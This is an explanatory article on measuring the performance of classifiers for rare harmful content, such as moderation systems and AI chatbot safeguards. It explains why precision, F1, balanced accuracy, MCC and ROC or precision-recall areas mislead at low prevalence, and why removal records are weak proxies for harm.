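# Evaluating classifiers of rare harmful content when the true labels cannot be observed

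## Why can the errors of a harmful-content classifier not simply be counted?

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates whether a post, an image, a chat message or the output of an AI model breaks a rule about what content is allowed. Social media platforms run these classifiers on what users upload, and AI chatbot companies run them on what users type and on the models' output. An item is whatever single unit the classifier judges, such as a post, an output, a whole conversation or an account.

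The classifier produces a score, usually between 0 and 1, and often a separate score for each kind of harm. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a text classifier at OpenAI with eight such scores, including one for self-harm and one for hateful content. The operator picks a threshold, and content is flagged if its score reaches that threshold.

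Bluesky, a social network, publishes its moderation labels as a public data stream, which lets outsiders trace what happens after a classifier scores an image. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a commercial service called Hive scores each image on a hundred visual categories, and a rule engine called Automod turns some of those scores into labels. Under the rules Bluesky published in 2024, a self-harm score of 0.96 or more triggers the label "self-harm". Depending on the label and the user's settings, the app then hides the post, covers it with a warning or only shows a badge. For some violations, Bluesky takes the post down.

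With AI models, a flag can trigger action before anyone sees the output. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists adding instructions to steer the model's response, stopping the response entirely in a narrow set of cases, and taking measures against the account. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human review.

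Setting the threshold means choosing between two kinds of error. A lower threshold catches more harmful items but also flags more harmless ones, and it still doesn't fix every miss. Singh and colleagues examined 36 unsafe image posts that Bluesky's automated system had let through. In 22 of them, a relevant score had come fairly close to the threshold. The other 14 scored high only in categories that no Automod rule uses, so a lower threshold would not have caught them.

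### The confusion matrix and its measures

Suppose we knew whether each item was truly harmful. Each item would then fall into one of the four cells of a confusion matrix, depending on whether it is harmful and whether the classifier flags it. For example, suppose a developer's model produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Classifier A flags 90% of the harmful outputs and 1% of the harmless ones.

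| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 correct flags (true positives, TP) | 100 misses (false negatives, FN) | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 false alarms (false positives, FP) | 989,010 correctly left alone (true negatives, TN) | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

All the usual measures are ratios of these counts. Most of them appear in the same form in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (Brabec, Komárek and colleagues, 2020). N is the total number of items.

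| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Classifier A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / N | 0.1% |
| Flag rate | share of all items that the classifier flags | (TP + FP) / N | 1.09% |
| Recall | share of harmful items that it flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of harmless items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 1% |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 8.3% |
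| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 15.1% |

Classifier A correctly labels 90% of the harmful outputs and 99% of the harmless ones, but only about one flag in twelve is correct. Its precision is this low because there are far more harmless outputs than harmful ones. It wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless outputs, which is 9,990, and correctly flags 90% of the 1,000 harmful ones, which is 900. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

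Brabec and colleagues write the same relation with Bayes' theorem:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence))

Recall is calculated only from harmful items and the false-positive rate only from harmless ones, so changing the proportion of harmful items affects neither, as long as the kinds of items within each group stay the same. Precision does depend on that proportion, and so does F1, because it is calculated partly from precision. Classifier A, unchanged, would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set in which half of the outputs were harmful.

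### What the operator of classifier A can see

The operator of a classifier never has the full confusion matrix. The operator of classifier A knows that the model produced 1,000,000 outputs and that the classifier flagged 10,890 of them. If reviewers read all the flagged outputs and judge them correctly, the operator also learns that 900 flags were right and 9,990 were wrong, which gives the precision. But the operator knows only how many outputs were not flagged, 989,110, and not that 100 of them are harmful.

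Suppose the classifier had missed 8,100 harmful outputs instead of 100. The model would then have produced 9,000 harmful outputs, and recall would be 10% instead of 90%. The operator would still see the same figures: 10,890 flags, 900 of them correct, for a precision of 8.3%. The false-positive rate would rise only from 1.00% to 1.01%, because nearly all outputs are harmless in both cases. Reviewing flags therefore lets the operator measure precision and, when harm is rare, estimate the false-positive rate well, but it provides almost no information about recall.

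Published figures from real systems are often of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a two-stage system that guards Anthropic's Claude models. Its developers ran it in shadow deployment from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, so it processed live traffic and recorded its decisions without acting on them. The first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the second, and the system as a whole had a refusal rate of 0.05%. Since false alarms can't outnumber flags, the rate of needless refusals could be no higher than that. But the same figure could come from a good classifier on traffic that contains hardly any harm or a poor one on traffic that contains much more. The paper also reports a different kind of evidence, how often testers discovered high-risk vulnerabilities.

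Four obstacles prevent evaluators from simply counting the classifier's errors, and removing one does not remove the others. Harmful items are rare. The available label records an event or somebody's opinion, and neither is the same as harm. The label also tends to arrive late. And hardly anyone checks the items that the classifier did not flag.

### Harmful items are rare

Many kinds of harmful content have a prevalence below 0.1%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful content with threats in 0.017%. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Prevalence is higher under a broad policy. Singh and colleagues applied all of Bluesky's harm categories, including nudity and rudeness, to 1,000 randomly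 drawn posts and judged 27 of them (2.7%) unsafe.

The figure also depends on what one counts. OpenAI's 0.05% is a share of messages, while its 0.15% estimate for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent is a share of the users active in a given week. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, counts views, so a violating image that a million people see weighs a million times as much as one that a single person sees.

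The most familiar measure, accuracy (the share of all items that the classifier gets right), is nearly useless when harmful content is rare. Classifier A has an accuracy of 98.99%, but a program that never flags anything would reach 99.9% on the same outputs. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they audited their own annotators. Agreement between annotators and auditors could be arbitrarily high because nearly every item was harmless and both groups marked it so.

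Low prevalence also means that random samples contain few harmful outputs. A random 1,000 of the outputs in the example would contain one harmful output on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none. Prevalence was higher on Bluesky, so Singh and colleagues had 27 unsafe posts in their sample. Bluesky had labelled 6 of them, which gives the reported recall of 22%. A conventional 95% confidence interval around that figure runs from about 11% to 41%. The sample therefore supports the finding that Bluesky misses most of what the annotators considered unsafe, but it is too small to establish the exact recall.

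Having people review every output would not solve the problem either. If reviewers read all 1,000,000 outputs, recognised every harmful one, and mislabelled only one harmless output in a thousand, they would report 1,999 outputs as harmful, of which 999 would be harmless. Dobi and colleagues similarly calculate for Pinterest that, at a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller with a false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about as many false detections as true ones.

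### The label is not the harm

The word "harmful" has so far covered three different things: actual harm, policy violations and recorded labels. If a model output explains how to make a poison, the actual harm is what happens to people because of it. The policy violation is the text's breach of a written rule against such instructions. The recorded label is what was entered in the database, whether a reviewer's "violation" mark, a user's report or the company's suspension of the account.

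Whether an answer violates the policy, whether it causes harm, and how a reviewer labels it are separate questions. An answer that violates the policy causes no harm if nobody ever follows its instructions, while one that the policy permits may still help someone to hurt another person. A tired reviewer can mislabel either of them.

Actual harm mostly happens out of the operator's sight, and it may depend as much on who reads the text as on the text itself. A reviewer can at least compare an item with a written policy, so the measures in the table take "harmful" to mean "in violation of the stated policy". A classifier with perfect recall under a badly drawn policy can therefore still miss a lot of harmful content. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues judge each item by the policy in force on the day in question, so a change of wording can make a previously acceptable image a violation. They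 use a language model as the labeller, and experts who check its false positives typically find material close to the policy line. The team counts these items as measurement errors, though it concedes that they reflect a worse experience for users.

Labelling is also unreliable. Markov and colleagues call the boundaries between categories "inherently subjective", and the right label can depend on context. The sentence "I will kill you" counts as violence in their taxonomy but may be unobjectionable in a novel. Even experts disagree. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's responses in conversations about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable.

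When annotators disagree with a moderation label on Bluesky, it can be hard to tell who is wrong. Annotators in a study by Singh and colleagues agreed with all 111 "porn" labels in their sample, but with only 50.9% of the 112 "rude" labels. Nearly all of the "rude" posts were replies, and the annotators saw them without the preceding thread, which Bluesky's moderators may have had. The disagreements therefore reflect a mix of moderators' mistakes, the annotators' missing context, and differences of opinion about what is rude.

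Dobi and colleagues point out that user reports miss content that people went looking for, and they found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports across Pinterest's policies.

### The label arrives late

Some content is labelled almost immediately. Singh and colleagues measured from the public log that Bluesky applied half of its "porn" labels within 5.5 seconds of posting. Labels that need human judgement took far longer. The median was 8.4 days for "rude" and 13 days for "intolerant" (discrimination against protected groups), and the slowest 5% of "intolerant" labels took more than 80 days. Some labels can also take a long time even when the median is short. Half of the "nudity" labels arrived within about 8 seconds, but one in twenty took longer than a month.

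If an operator scored a classifier against these labels one week after posting, more than half of the eventual "rude" labels would still be missing. The operator would count each correct flag on such a post as a false alarm, and each miss as a correct decision to leave a harmless post alone. The measured delays leave out any posts that Bluesky had not yet labeled when the researchers collected the data.

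### Few people look at unflagged items

Moderators on a large platform mostly see posts that users report or a system surfaces, so they can miss others. In the random sample of Bluesky posts, 27 were unsafe. Ten of these belonged to categories that Bluesky labels mainly by machine, and it had caught 6 of them. The other 17 belonged to categories that depend on human moderators, and according to Singh and colleagues, none had a label. No log entry records these 17 as errors, and they were found only because three researchers read posts that nobody had flagged.

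Privacy rules also limit the reading of private conversations at random. By default, Anthropic employees cannot open a consumer's conversations with Claude unless the user shares them with feedback or the company needs to review them to enforce its usage policy. Users have good reason to want this protection, but it also means that flags are one of the main ways conversations reach a human reader.

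Evidence of missed harms may also be deleted sooner than evidence from flagged chats. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat for up to two years and its classification scores for up to seven, but it normally removes a chat from its storage within 30 days of the user deleting it. If a harm is discovered after two months, the conversation behind it may be gone because no classifier flagged it.

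Even where the rules allow someone to read the unflagged outputs, harmful ones are rarer there than in the full set, because classifier A has already removed most of them. About one in 9,900 of the 989,110 unflagged outputs is a miss. A reviewer who read 1,000 of them at random would find no misses roughly nine times out of ten, and would find none almost as often if recall were 80%.

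## Why can the F1 score mislead, and what should be reported with it or instead?

Suppose for now that the operator knows the true label of every output and so has the whole confusion matrix. Comparing two classifiers can still be hard, because one may miss less harm while the other raises fewer false alarms. Many evaluations rank classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but F1 can rank the worse classifier higher.

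F1 comes from research on search engines. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2023), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, trace it to Van Rijsbergen's 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*. F1 suits someone searching a document collection, who wants the results to contain most of the relevant documents and few irrelevant ones, and doesn't care how many irrelevant documents were left out. Christen and colleagues find little justification for its later spread to classification in general, where researchers often defend it only by saying that others in the field use it.

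### F1 changes with prevalence

In terms of the counts in the confusion matrix, F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Now write π for prevalence, t for recall and f for the false-positive rate. As shares of all items, the correct flags are πt, the misses are π(1 − t) and the false alarms are (1 − π)f. Substituting these gives

F1 = 2πt / (πt + (1 − π)f + π)

Williams (2021), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, derives an equivalent formula from the ratio of positive to negative items.

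Classifier A has a recall of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01. On a balanced test set, where half of the outputs are harmful, its F1 is 0.9 / (0.45 + 0.005 + 0.5) = 0.94. At the real prevalence of 0.1%, its F1 is 0.0018 / (0.0009 + 0.00999 + 0.001) = 0.15. The middle term of each denominator is the proportion of outputs that are false alarms. It makes up 0.5% of the denominator on the balanced set and 84% at the real prevalence.

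A program that flags everything has t = 1 and f = 1, which gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π). That is 0.67 on a balanced test set and 0.002 at a prevalence of 0.1%. Readers therefore need the prevalence to judge an F1 of 0.67, which may be respectable at 0.1% but is no better than flagging everything on a balanced test set.

Now suppose the developer has a second candidate, classifier B, which flags 60% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

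| Per 1,000,000 outputs, 1,000 of them harmful | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 900 | 600 |
| Misses | 100 | 400 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 999 |
| Precision | 8.3% | 37.5% |
| F1 at this prevalence (0.1%) | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| F1 on a balanced test set | 0.94 | 0.75 |

A has the higher F1 on the balanced set, but B has the higher F1 at the real prevalence, and the two scores cross at a prevalence of about 1.7%. Brabec and colleagues show the same kind of reversal with two classifiers of their own, and warn that researchers could pick whichever prevalence makes their method look best. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting a single score.

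F1's dependence on prevalence also makes comparisons over time and between kinds of harm unreliable. If the prevalence doubled to 0.2% next month, A's F1 would rise from 0.15 to 0.26 with no change to the classifier. If some labels had not yet arrived, F1 would also depend on when it was computed. At the prevalences that Markov and colleagues found in OpenAI's user prompts, a classifier with A's recall and false-positive rate for both kinds of harm would have an F1 of 0.07 for self-harm and 0.03 for hateful content with threats.

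The F1 score also depends on which class it refers to. A's F1 for the harmless class is 0.995. Its macro-F1, the plain average over the two classes, is 0.57, and its average weighted by class size is 0.99. Any of these can appear in a report as "F1", so a very high F1 on rare harm is a reason to check which one was reported.

### The classifier with the higher F1 can be the more costly one

At the real prevalence, B's F1 is three times A's, but the choice between them depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Replacing B with A would catch 300 more harmful outputs and raise 8,991 more false alarms, or about 30 extra false alarms for each extra catch. A is therefore the better choice if a miss is worse than about 30 false alarms, and B is otherwise.

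F1 doesn't account for how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed case. If a flag only sends an output to a reviewer who needs half a minute to read it, 30 false alarms take 15 minutes of the reviewer's time, and most people would accept that to catch instructions for a weapon. But if a flag suspends the user's account, wrongly suspending 30 accounts to catch one rude reply would do far more harm than good.

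The general rule is to compare expected costs. Per item, the expected cost is

cost of a miss × π(1 − t) + cost of a false alarm × (1 − π)f

With a false alarm as the unit of cost, the totals for the million outputs are as follows.

| Cost of one miss | Never flag | Classifier B | Classifier A | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,399 | 10,090 | 999,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,999 | 10,990 | 999,000 |
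| 100 | 100,000 | 40,999 | 19,990 | 999,000 |

The operator doesn't need to know exactly how much weight to give a miss relative to a false alarm. Among these four options, B is best if a miss counts as much as about 1.7 to 30 false alarms, and A is best from there up to nearly 10,000. A team that can't agree whether the right figure is 100 or 1,000 can still agree on A. The method gives every miss the same weight, which is a weakness because a policy category usually contains both trivial and grave violations. Where severity varies a lot, the operator needs a separate weight, and probably a separate threshold, for each level of severity.

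F-beta generalises F1 by giving recall more weight as β increases. A common choice, β = 2, still ranks B first, at 0.54 against 0.30 for A. A scores higher only when β exceeds about 4.1, a value that would be hard to choose without working backwards from the costs.

### What F1 does to the threshold

Developers also use F1 to choose the threshold, so the hidden trade-off directly affects what the classifier flags. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that if the scores are calibrated (for example, 20% of outputs with a score of 0.2 are harmful), the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the maximum F1.

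F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), and its denominator equals the number of flagged outputs plus the number of harmful outputs. Flagging one more output therefore adds 1 to the denominator. If that output has probability p of being harmful, flagging it also adds 2p to the numerator on average. This raises F1 only if 2p is greater than the current F1, so to maximize F1, flagging should stop at p = F1/2.

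If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag an output whenever its probability of being harmful is at least 1 / (1 + m). For m = 30, that threshold is 3.2%. But if the best attainable F1 is 0.46, maximising F1 puts the threshold at 23%, which would be right only if a miss were 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. Outputs with a probability between 3.2% and 23% would then go unflagged, although flagging them would give a lower expected loss.

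The weight F1 implicitly gives a miss, relative to a false alarm, also changes with the quality of the classifier. If a better model raised the best attainable F1 to 0.9, the threshold would be 45% and a miss would count as 1.2 false alarms. That weight would be almost two thirds lower than before, even though a missed output would do users the same harm.

Lipton and colleagues describe two more odd consequences of maximising F1. First, whether to flag an item depends on the other items in the batch. If an item has a probability of 0.1 and everything else in a large batch has 0.5, the best F1 is close to 2/3, so the threshold is about 1/3 and the item isn't flagged. The same item is flagged in a batch where it has the highest probability. Second, a classifier that has learned nothing and gives every item the same score gets its highest F1 by flagging everything. This can happen in practice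 when a developer tunes one threshold per category to maximise the average F1 over many categories. In a case study of 26,853 subject labels for medical articles, Lipton and colleagues show that if the useful features for the rare labels are lost, the tuned system assigns those labels frequently. A moderation system with many rare harm categories could fail in the same way.

The cost-based threshold needs probabilities that hold at the real prevalence, but developers often train on data with a much larger share of harmful examples than real traffic contains. Williams shows that the class ratio in the training data adds a constant to a classifier's log odds, so developers can correct for it. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs gives an output a 90% probability of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the prior odds are 1 to 999,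 so the corrected odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. With m = 30, the classifier should not flag this output.

### Few harmful items make F1 unstable

At a prevalence of 0.1%, even a random sample of 20,000 outputs would contain only about 20 harmful ones. Classifier B would typically flag 12 of these, miss 8 and raise 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 24 / 52 = 0.46.

Converting this F1 score to a proportion makes its uncertainty easier to calculate. *An Interpretable Transformation of the F-measure* (Hand, Christen and Kirielle, 2020) proposes reporting F1 / (2 − F1), which equals TP / (TP + FP + FN). This is the number of correct flags divided by the number of items that are harmful, flagged or both. Here it is 12 out of 40, or 30%. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 18% to 45%, which converts back to an F1 between 0.31 and 0.62. The interval for recall alone, 12 out of 20, runs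 from 39% to 78%. Another classifier that scores 0.55 on the same sample may well be no better than B, and a fall in quarterly F1 from 0.55 to 0.40 may be due to sampling error.

### What speaks for F1

Powers (2015) writes in *What the F-measure doesn't measure* that the measure "is based on a mistake" and is unsuitable in most contexts. But F1 avoids the main fault of accuracy because it doesn't count the easy, harmless cases that any classifier gets right, so a rule that never flags anything scores zero. *On the Bayes-optimality of F-measure maximizers* (2013) gives this as the main argument for F1, which balances performance on the rare and the common class better than the error rate does.

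Because F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, it gives a low score to a classifier that flags everything when harmful content is rare. At a prevalence of 0.1%, such a classifier has 100% recall and 0.1% precision, so its F1 is 0.2%, while the ordinary average would be 50%. This protection mostly disappears on a balanced test set, where flagging everything gives an F1 of 67%.

F1 weights misses against false alarms without making the relative weight explicit. This is a bigger problem than its omission of true negatives, which critics often object to. That omission seems minor when harm is rare, because F1 still counts false alarms and the number of true negatives is close to the total number of items anyway. F1 at the real prevalence works as a quick check that a classifier does something useful, but it can't be used to choose between A and B.

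### What the other measures show and hide

The most useful figures to publish are recall and the false-positive rate at the threshold in use, the numbers of harmful and harmless items used to estimate them, and the assumed prevalence. Readers can calculate the other measures from these. Several summary measures can then be reported with F1 or instead of it.

| Measure | Classifier A | Classifier B | What it leaves out |
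|---|---|---|---|
| Precision at 0.1% prevalence | 8.3% | 37.5% | the misses |
| Recall at a fixed false-positive rate or review budget | needs the scores | needs the scores | performance at any other limit |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.945 | 0.800 | how far false alarms outnumber catches |
| Matthews coefficient at 0.1% prevalence | 0.27 | 0.47 | the costs of the two errors |
| Expected cost, if a miss costs 100 false alarms | 19,990 | 40,999 | doubts about the cost, differences in severity |

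**Precision at the real prevalence.** Test sets usually contain far more harmful items than live traffic, so the precision measured on them is too high. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, give a correction that needs only the counts from the test set:

adjusted precision = a × TP / (a × TP + b × FP)

Here, a is the real prevalence divided by the prevalence in the test set, and b is the same ratio for the share of harmless outputs. Suppose A makes 900 correct flags and 10 false alarms on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless outputs. Its raw precision is 98.9%. With a = 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 and b = 0.999 / 0.5 = 1.998, the adjusted precision is 1.8 / (1.8 + 19.98) = 8.3%, as in the confusion matrix. Using the adjusted precision in the F1 formula corrects F1 too.

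The correction assumes that the harmless test items resemble harmless traffic. If the developer filled the test set with borderline cases, the measured false-positive rate will be higher than the rate on live traffic, and the adjusted precision will be too low.

It also magnifies any error in the false-positive rate. On 1,000 harmless outputs, B would raise about one false alarm. The 95% interval for its false-positive rate would run from about 0.02% to 0.56%, so B's precision at the real prevalence could be roughly 10% to 77%, even if its recall were known exactly. Measuring a rate of 0.1% to within a tenth of its value takes about 380,000 harmless outputs.

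The test set does not seem to need the real prevalence, as long as it has enough items of each class, because the formula for adjusted precision corrects for the proportions. Brabec and Machlica advised in 2018 that the test set should resemble the real distribution as closely as possible, ideally with no resampling, but two years later Brabec and colleagues argued against deliberately matching the prevalence. A developer with 1,000 harmful and 100,000 harmless test outputs would have to discard 900 of the harmful ones to reach a prevalence of 0.1%, and would then know recall much less precisely. Brabec and colleagues also prove that the uncertainty in adjusted precision is never larger than the relative uncertainty in recall or in the false-positive rate, whichever is larger. If both rates are accurate to within a tenth of their value, the adjusted precision is off by at most 10 percentage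 points.

**Recall at a fixed limit.** The number of available reviewers often limits how many flags an operator can check. It then makes sense to compare how much harm each classifier catches within that limit. Suppose the reviewers can read 2,000 flags per million outputs. B raises 1,599, so they can read them all and would find 600 harmful outputs. A raises 10,890. If they read a random 2,000 of those, they would find about 165.

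But if A also provides scores, reviewers would start with its highest-scoring flags instead of reading them at random, and they might find more or fewer harmful outputs than with B. A recall of 90% at a false-positive rate of 1% doesn't show which, because it doesn't describe how the flagged outputs are ranked. A fair comparison requires raising A's threshold until A produces the same number of flags as B, or has the same false-positive rate, and then comparing recall.

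A limit on the number of flags can lower recall when harmful outputs become more common. If 5,000 of the million outputs were harmful, 2,000 flags could catch at most 40% of them, even with a perfect classifier. Limiting the false-positive rate avoids this but lets the workload grow. A third option is to limit the share of flags that are false alarms. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) takes this approach and averages the best attainable recall over all possible limits. Under a limit of 70%, for example, B would qualify at its present threshold (62.5% of its flags are wrong), but A would not.

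**Balanced accuracy** is the average of recall and the share of harmless items that the classifier does not flag. It doesn't depend on prevalence, so it can be compared across months and categories. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing model judges, the language models whose verdicts serve as reference labels, and reports a real case that resembles A and B. Among 1,000 items at Meta, 83 of which were violations, one judge had 20 misses and 133 false alarms, while another had 36 misses and 69 false alarms. F1 was slightly higher for the second judge (0.47 against 0.45), but balanced accuracy was higher for the first (0.81 against 0.75). The first judge is better if a miss is worse than about four false alarms.

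Balanced accuracy also implicitly weights misses against false alarms. Because it averages the two classes equally, one miss counts as much as (1 − π)/π false alarms, which is 11 in the Meta case and 999 in the running example. A classifier with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have a balanced accuracy of 0.95, slightly higher than A's. But it would raise 49,950 false alarms. Compared with A, that is about 800 extra false alarms for each additional harmful output caught. Balanced accuracy is a poor guide for an operator who has to review the flags.

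**The Matthews coefficient.** This is the correlation between the flags and the true labels, and it runs from −1 to 1:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is usually recommended because it uses all four cells of the confusion matrix. When harm is rare, however, it behaves much like F1. Classifier A scores 0.27 and classifier B scores 0.47 at the real prevalence, while on a balanced set A leads by 0.89 to 0.65. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) point out in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that MCC is also harder to interpret than precision. A precision of 33% means that a third of the flags are right, whereas an MCC of 0.47 has no such simple interpretation.

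Reporting several measures may leave no clear winner, because different measures can rank the same classifiers differently. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, ranked four classifiers on two datasets by ten measures and found that a classifier's rank could change radically from one measure to the next. They advise choosing the measure based on the purpose of the classification, before seeing which classifier scores best.

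### The dispute over precision-recall and ROC curves

The measures in the table describe a classifier at one threshold or limit. A and B might be the same model at two thresholds, since raising a threshold lowers both recall and the false-positive rate. Across all thresholds, the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, and the precision-recall curve plots precision against recall. Researchers often summarise either curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a perfect ranking. Random scores give an ROC area of 0.5 and a precision-recall area equal to the prevalence, here 0.001.

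The standard advice has long been to prefer precision-recall plots to ROC plots when positives are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate the reason with a classifier whose recall is 60% and whose false-positive rate is 40%. With 10 positives and 10 negatives, its precision is 60%. With 5 positives and 15 negatives, its precision drops to 33%, but its recall and false-positive rate, and therefore its ROC point, don't change. They conclude that ROC plots give readers too favourable an impression. *VAE-Inf* (2026) still cites their paper in choosing measures for tasks such as detecting credit card fraud, and *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) warns that ROC area "can be deceptive under severe class imbalance".

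Two papers from 2024 argue that this advice rests on a misunderstanding. In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) simulated three classifiers of different quality on datasets with positive-to-negative ratios of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99, a thousand times each. Each classifier's typical area under the ROC curve stayed the same at every ratio, while its area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. In another simulation, the same point on the ROC curve had a precision of 0.87 at 1:9 and 0.39 at 1:99. They argue that the ROC curve leaves out nothing needed to judge the classifier here, because precision can be calculated from the curve once the prevalence is known.

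They also tried to remove the effect of prevalence from the precision-recall area by subtracting the score of a random classifier, or dividing by it. Neither worked, because the area alone doesn't contain enough information, though the whole curve does. Williams took a precision-recall curve from a balanced test set, recalculated the precision at each level of recall for a ratio of 1:10, and got a close match to the curve measured at that ratio. So a developer who publishes the whole curve and the prevalence of the test set allows others to adapt the curve to a different prevalence.

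McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, compare the areas under the ROC and precision-recall curves. Both can be calculated by setting the threshold at each harmful item's score in turn. The ROC area is 1 minus the average false-positive rate at these thresholds, and the precision-recall area is 1 minus the average share of flags that are false alarms. If a better model swaps a harmful item with the harmless one ranked just above it, the ROC area rises by the same amount wherever in the ranking this happens, but the precision-recall area rises more near the top.

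If the top-ranked of the million outputs is harmless and the second is harmful, swapping them raises the precision at the harmful output from 1/2 to 1. The same swap at the bottom of A's 10,890 flags raises the precision there from 900/10,890 to 900/10,889. The first swap adds about 66,000 times as much to the precision-recall area as the second, but both add the same amount to the ROC area.

McDermott and colleagues conclude from this that the choice should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, whatever the prevalence. Where misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening, they recommend the ROC area, because the threshold will be low and mistakes at the top of the ranking won't affect who gets missed. They recommend the precision-recall area where false alarms are much worse than misses, for instance when choosing a few molecules for expensive trials. They found 424 papers claiming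 that precision-recall area is better for rare classes. Of these, 167 gave no source, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

Choosing a model by the area under the precision-recall curve can also be unfair. The highest scores tend to come from groups in which positives are common, so the choice can favour those groups. For a harm classifier, the groups might be languages or regions. In one simulation with two groups, repeatedly picking the version with the larger area improved the ranking within the group with 5% prevalence and worsened it within the group with 1% prevalence. The evidence from real data is weaker. On four public datasets, the results were mixed where the two groups had similar prevalence, and the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased.

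Their argument about what the areas reward seems correct, but the recommendation to use ROC area when misses are costly doesn't carry over easily to rare harmful content. It assumes that the operator can tolerate the false alarms that come with a low threshold. For the million outputs, a false-positive rate of 10% would mean almost 100,000 false alarms, so the developer would probably never use 90% of the ROC curve's horizontal axis, no matter how bad a miss is. Brabec and Machlica made this point about network intrusion detection, where they put the useful range at false-positive rates of 0.01% or less. The other 99.99% of the area is then noise, and in one of their examples the classifier with the larger total area performs worse in the useful range.

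Richardson and colleagues accept that the full area under the ROC curve can mislead when two curves cross, and suggest measuring only the area below a chosen false-positive rate. Like the full area, this partial area does not change with prevalence, and it can still distinguish two classifiers that differ at the top of the ranking. Their cut-off of 10% would be too high for the running example, where about 1% would be closer to what reviewers could handle.

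Areas under a curve are most useful before the threshold is chosen, for example when a developer compares early versions of a model. Once the operator has fixed a threshold, it is better to compare recall and the false-positive rate at that threshold because, as Hand and colleagues note, a ranking by area may not match how the classifiers perform there.

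## What does the removal of content tell us about whether it was harmful?

Calculating recall and the false-positive rate requires true labels, which operators rarely have. They do have a record of events, such as the removal of a post, the suspension of an account or a deletion by the author. Evaluators often use such an event as a proxy label, counting the removed items as harmful and everything else as harmless. Removal data takes almost no effort to collect and covers every item, but an audit of Twitter found that removal was a very weak indicator of whether a tweet was hateful.

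### The routes to a removal record

A harmful post is recorded as removed only if several conditions are met. A user or a classifier has to flag it. Unless the platform removes it automatically, a reviewer has to get to it, interpret the policy as prohibiting it, and choose removal over a milder measure such as a warning. The removal also has to be upheld if someone appeals.

Each step of moderation loses some violating posts, and the losses compound. Suppose a platform's systems flag half of the posts that violate its policy, reviewers examine 60% of those and decide correctly on 80% of the posts they examine, and appeals overturn 5% of the correct removals. Only 23% of the violating posts would end up with the label "removed", even though no step loses more than half of the posts that reach it.

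Harmless posts also disappear, because users delete posts, close their accounts or make them private. When a platform suspends an account for one offence, it also takes down everything else the account has posted. *I Wish I Didn't Say That!* (Petrović, Osborne and Lavrenko, 2013) checked the accounts behind 200,000 deleted tweets. For 85.2% of the tweets, the account was still public, so the user had probably deleted the tweet by hand. Another 12.2% came from accounts that had become private, and 2.6% from accounts that no longer existed.

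Many deletions are trivial. In *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter* (2022), Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly found that about 14% of deletions looked like corrections, because one of the user's next three tweets was nearly identical. Some removals are mistakes. In *Russo-Ukrainian War* (2023), Shevtsov, Kontogiorgakis and colleagues report that Twitter suspended researchers who were sharing open-source material about the invasion, then called the suspensions unintentional and restored the accounts. Labels collected before the accounts were restored would have marked these researchers as violators.

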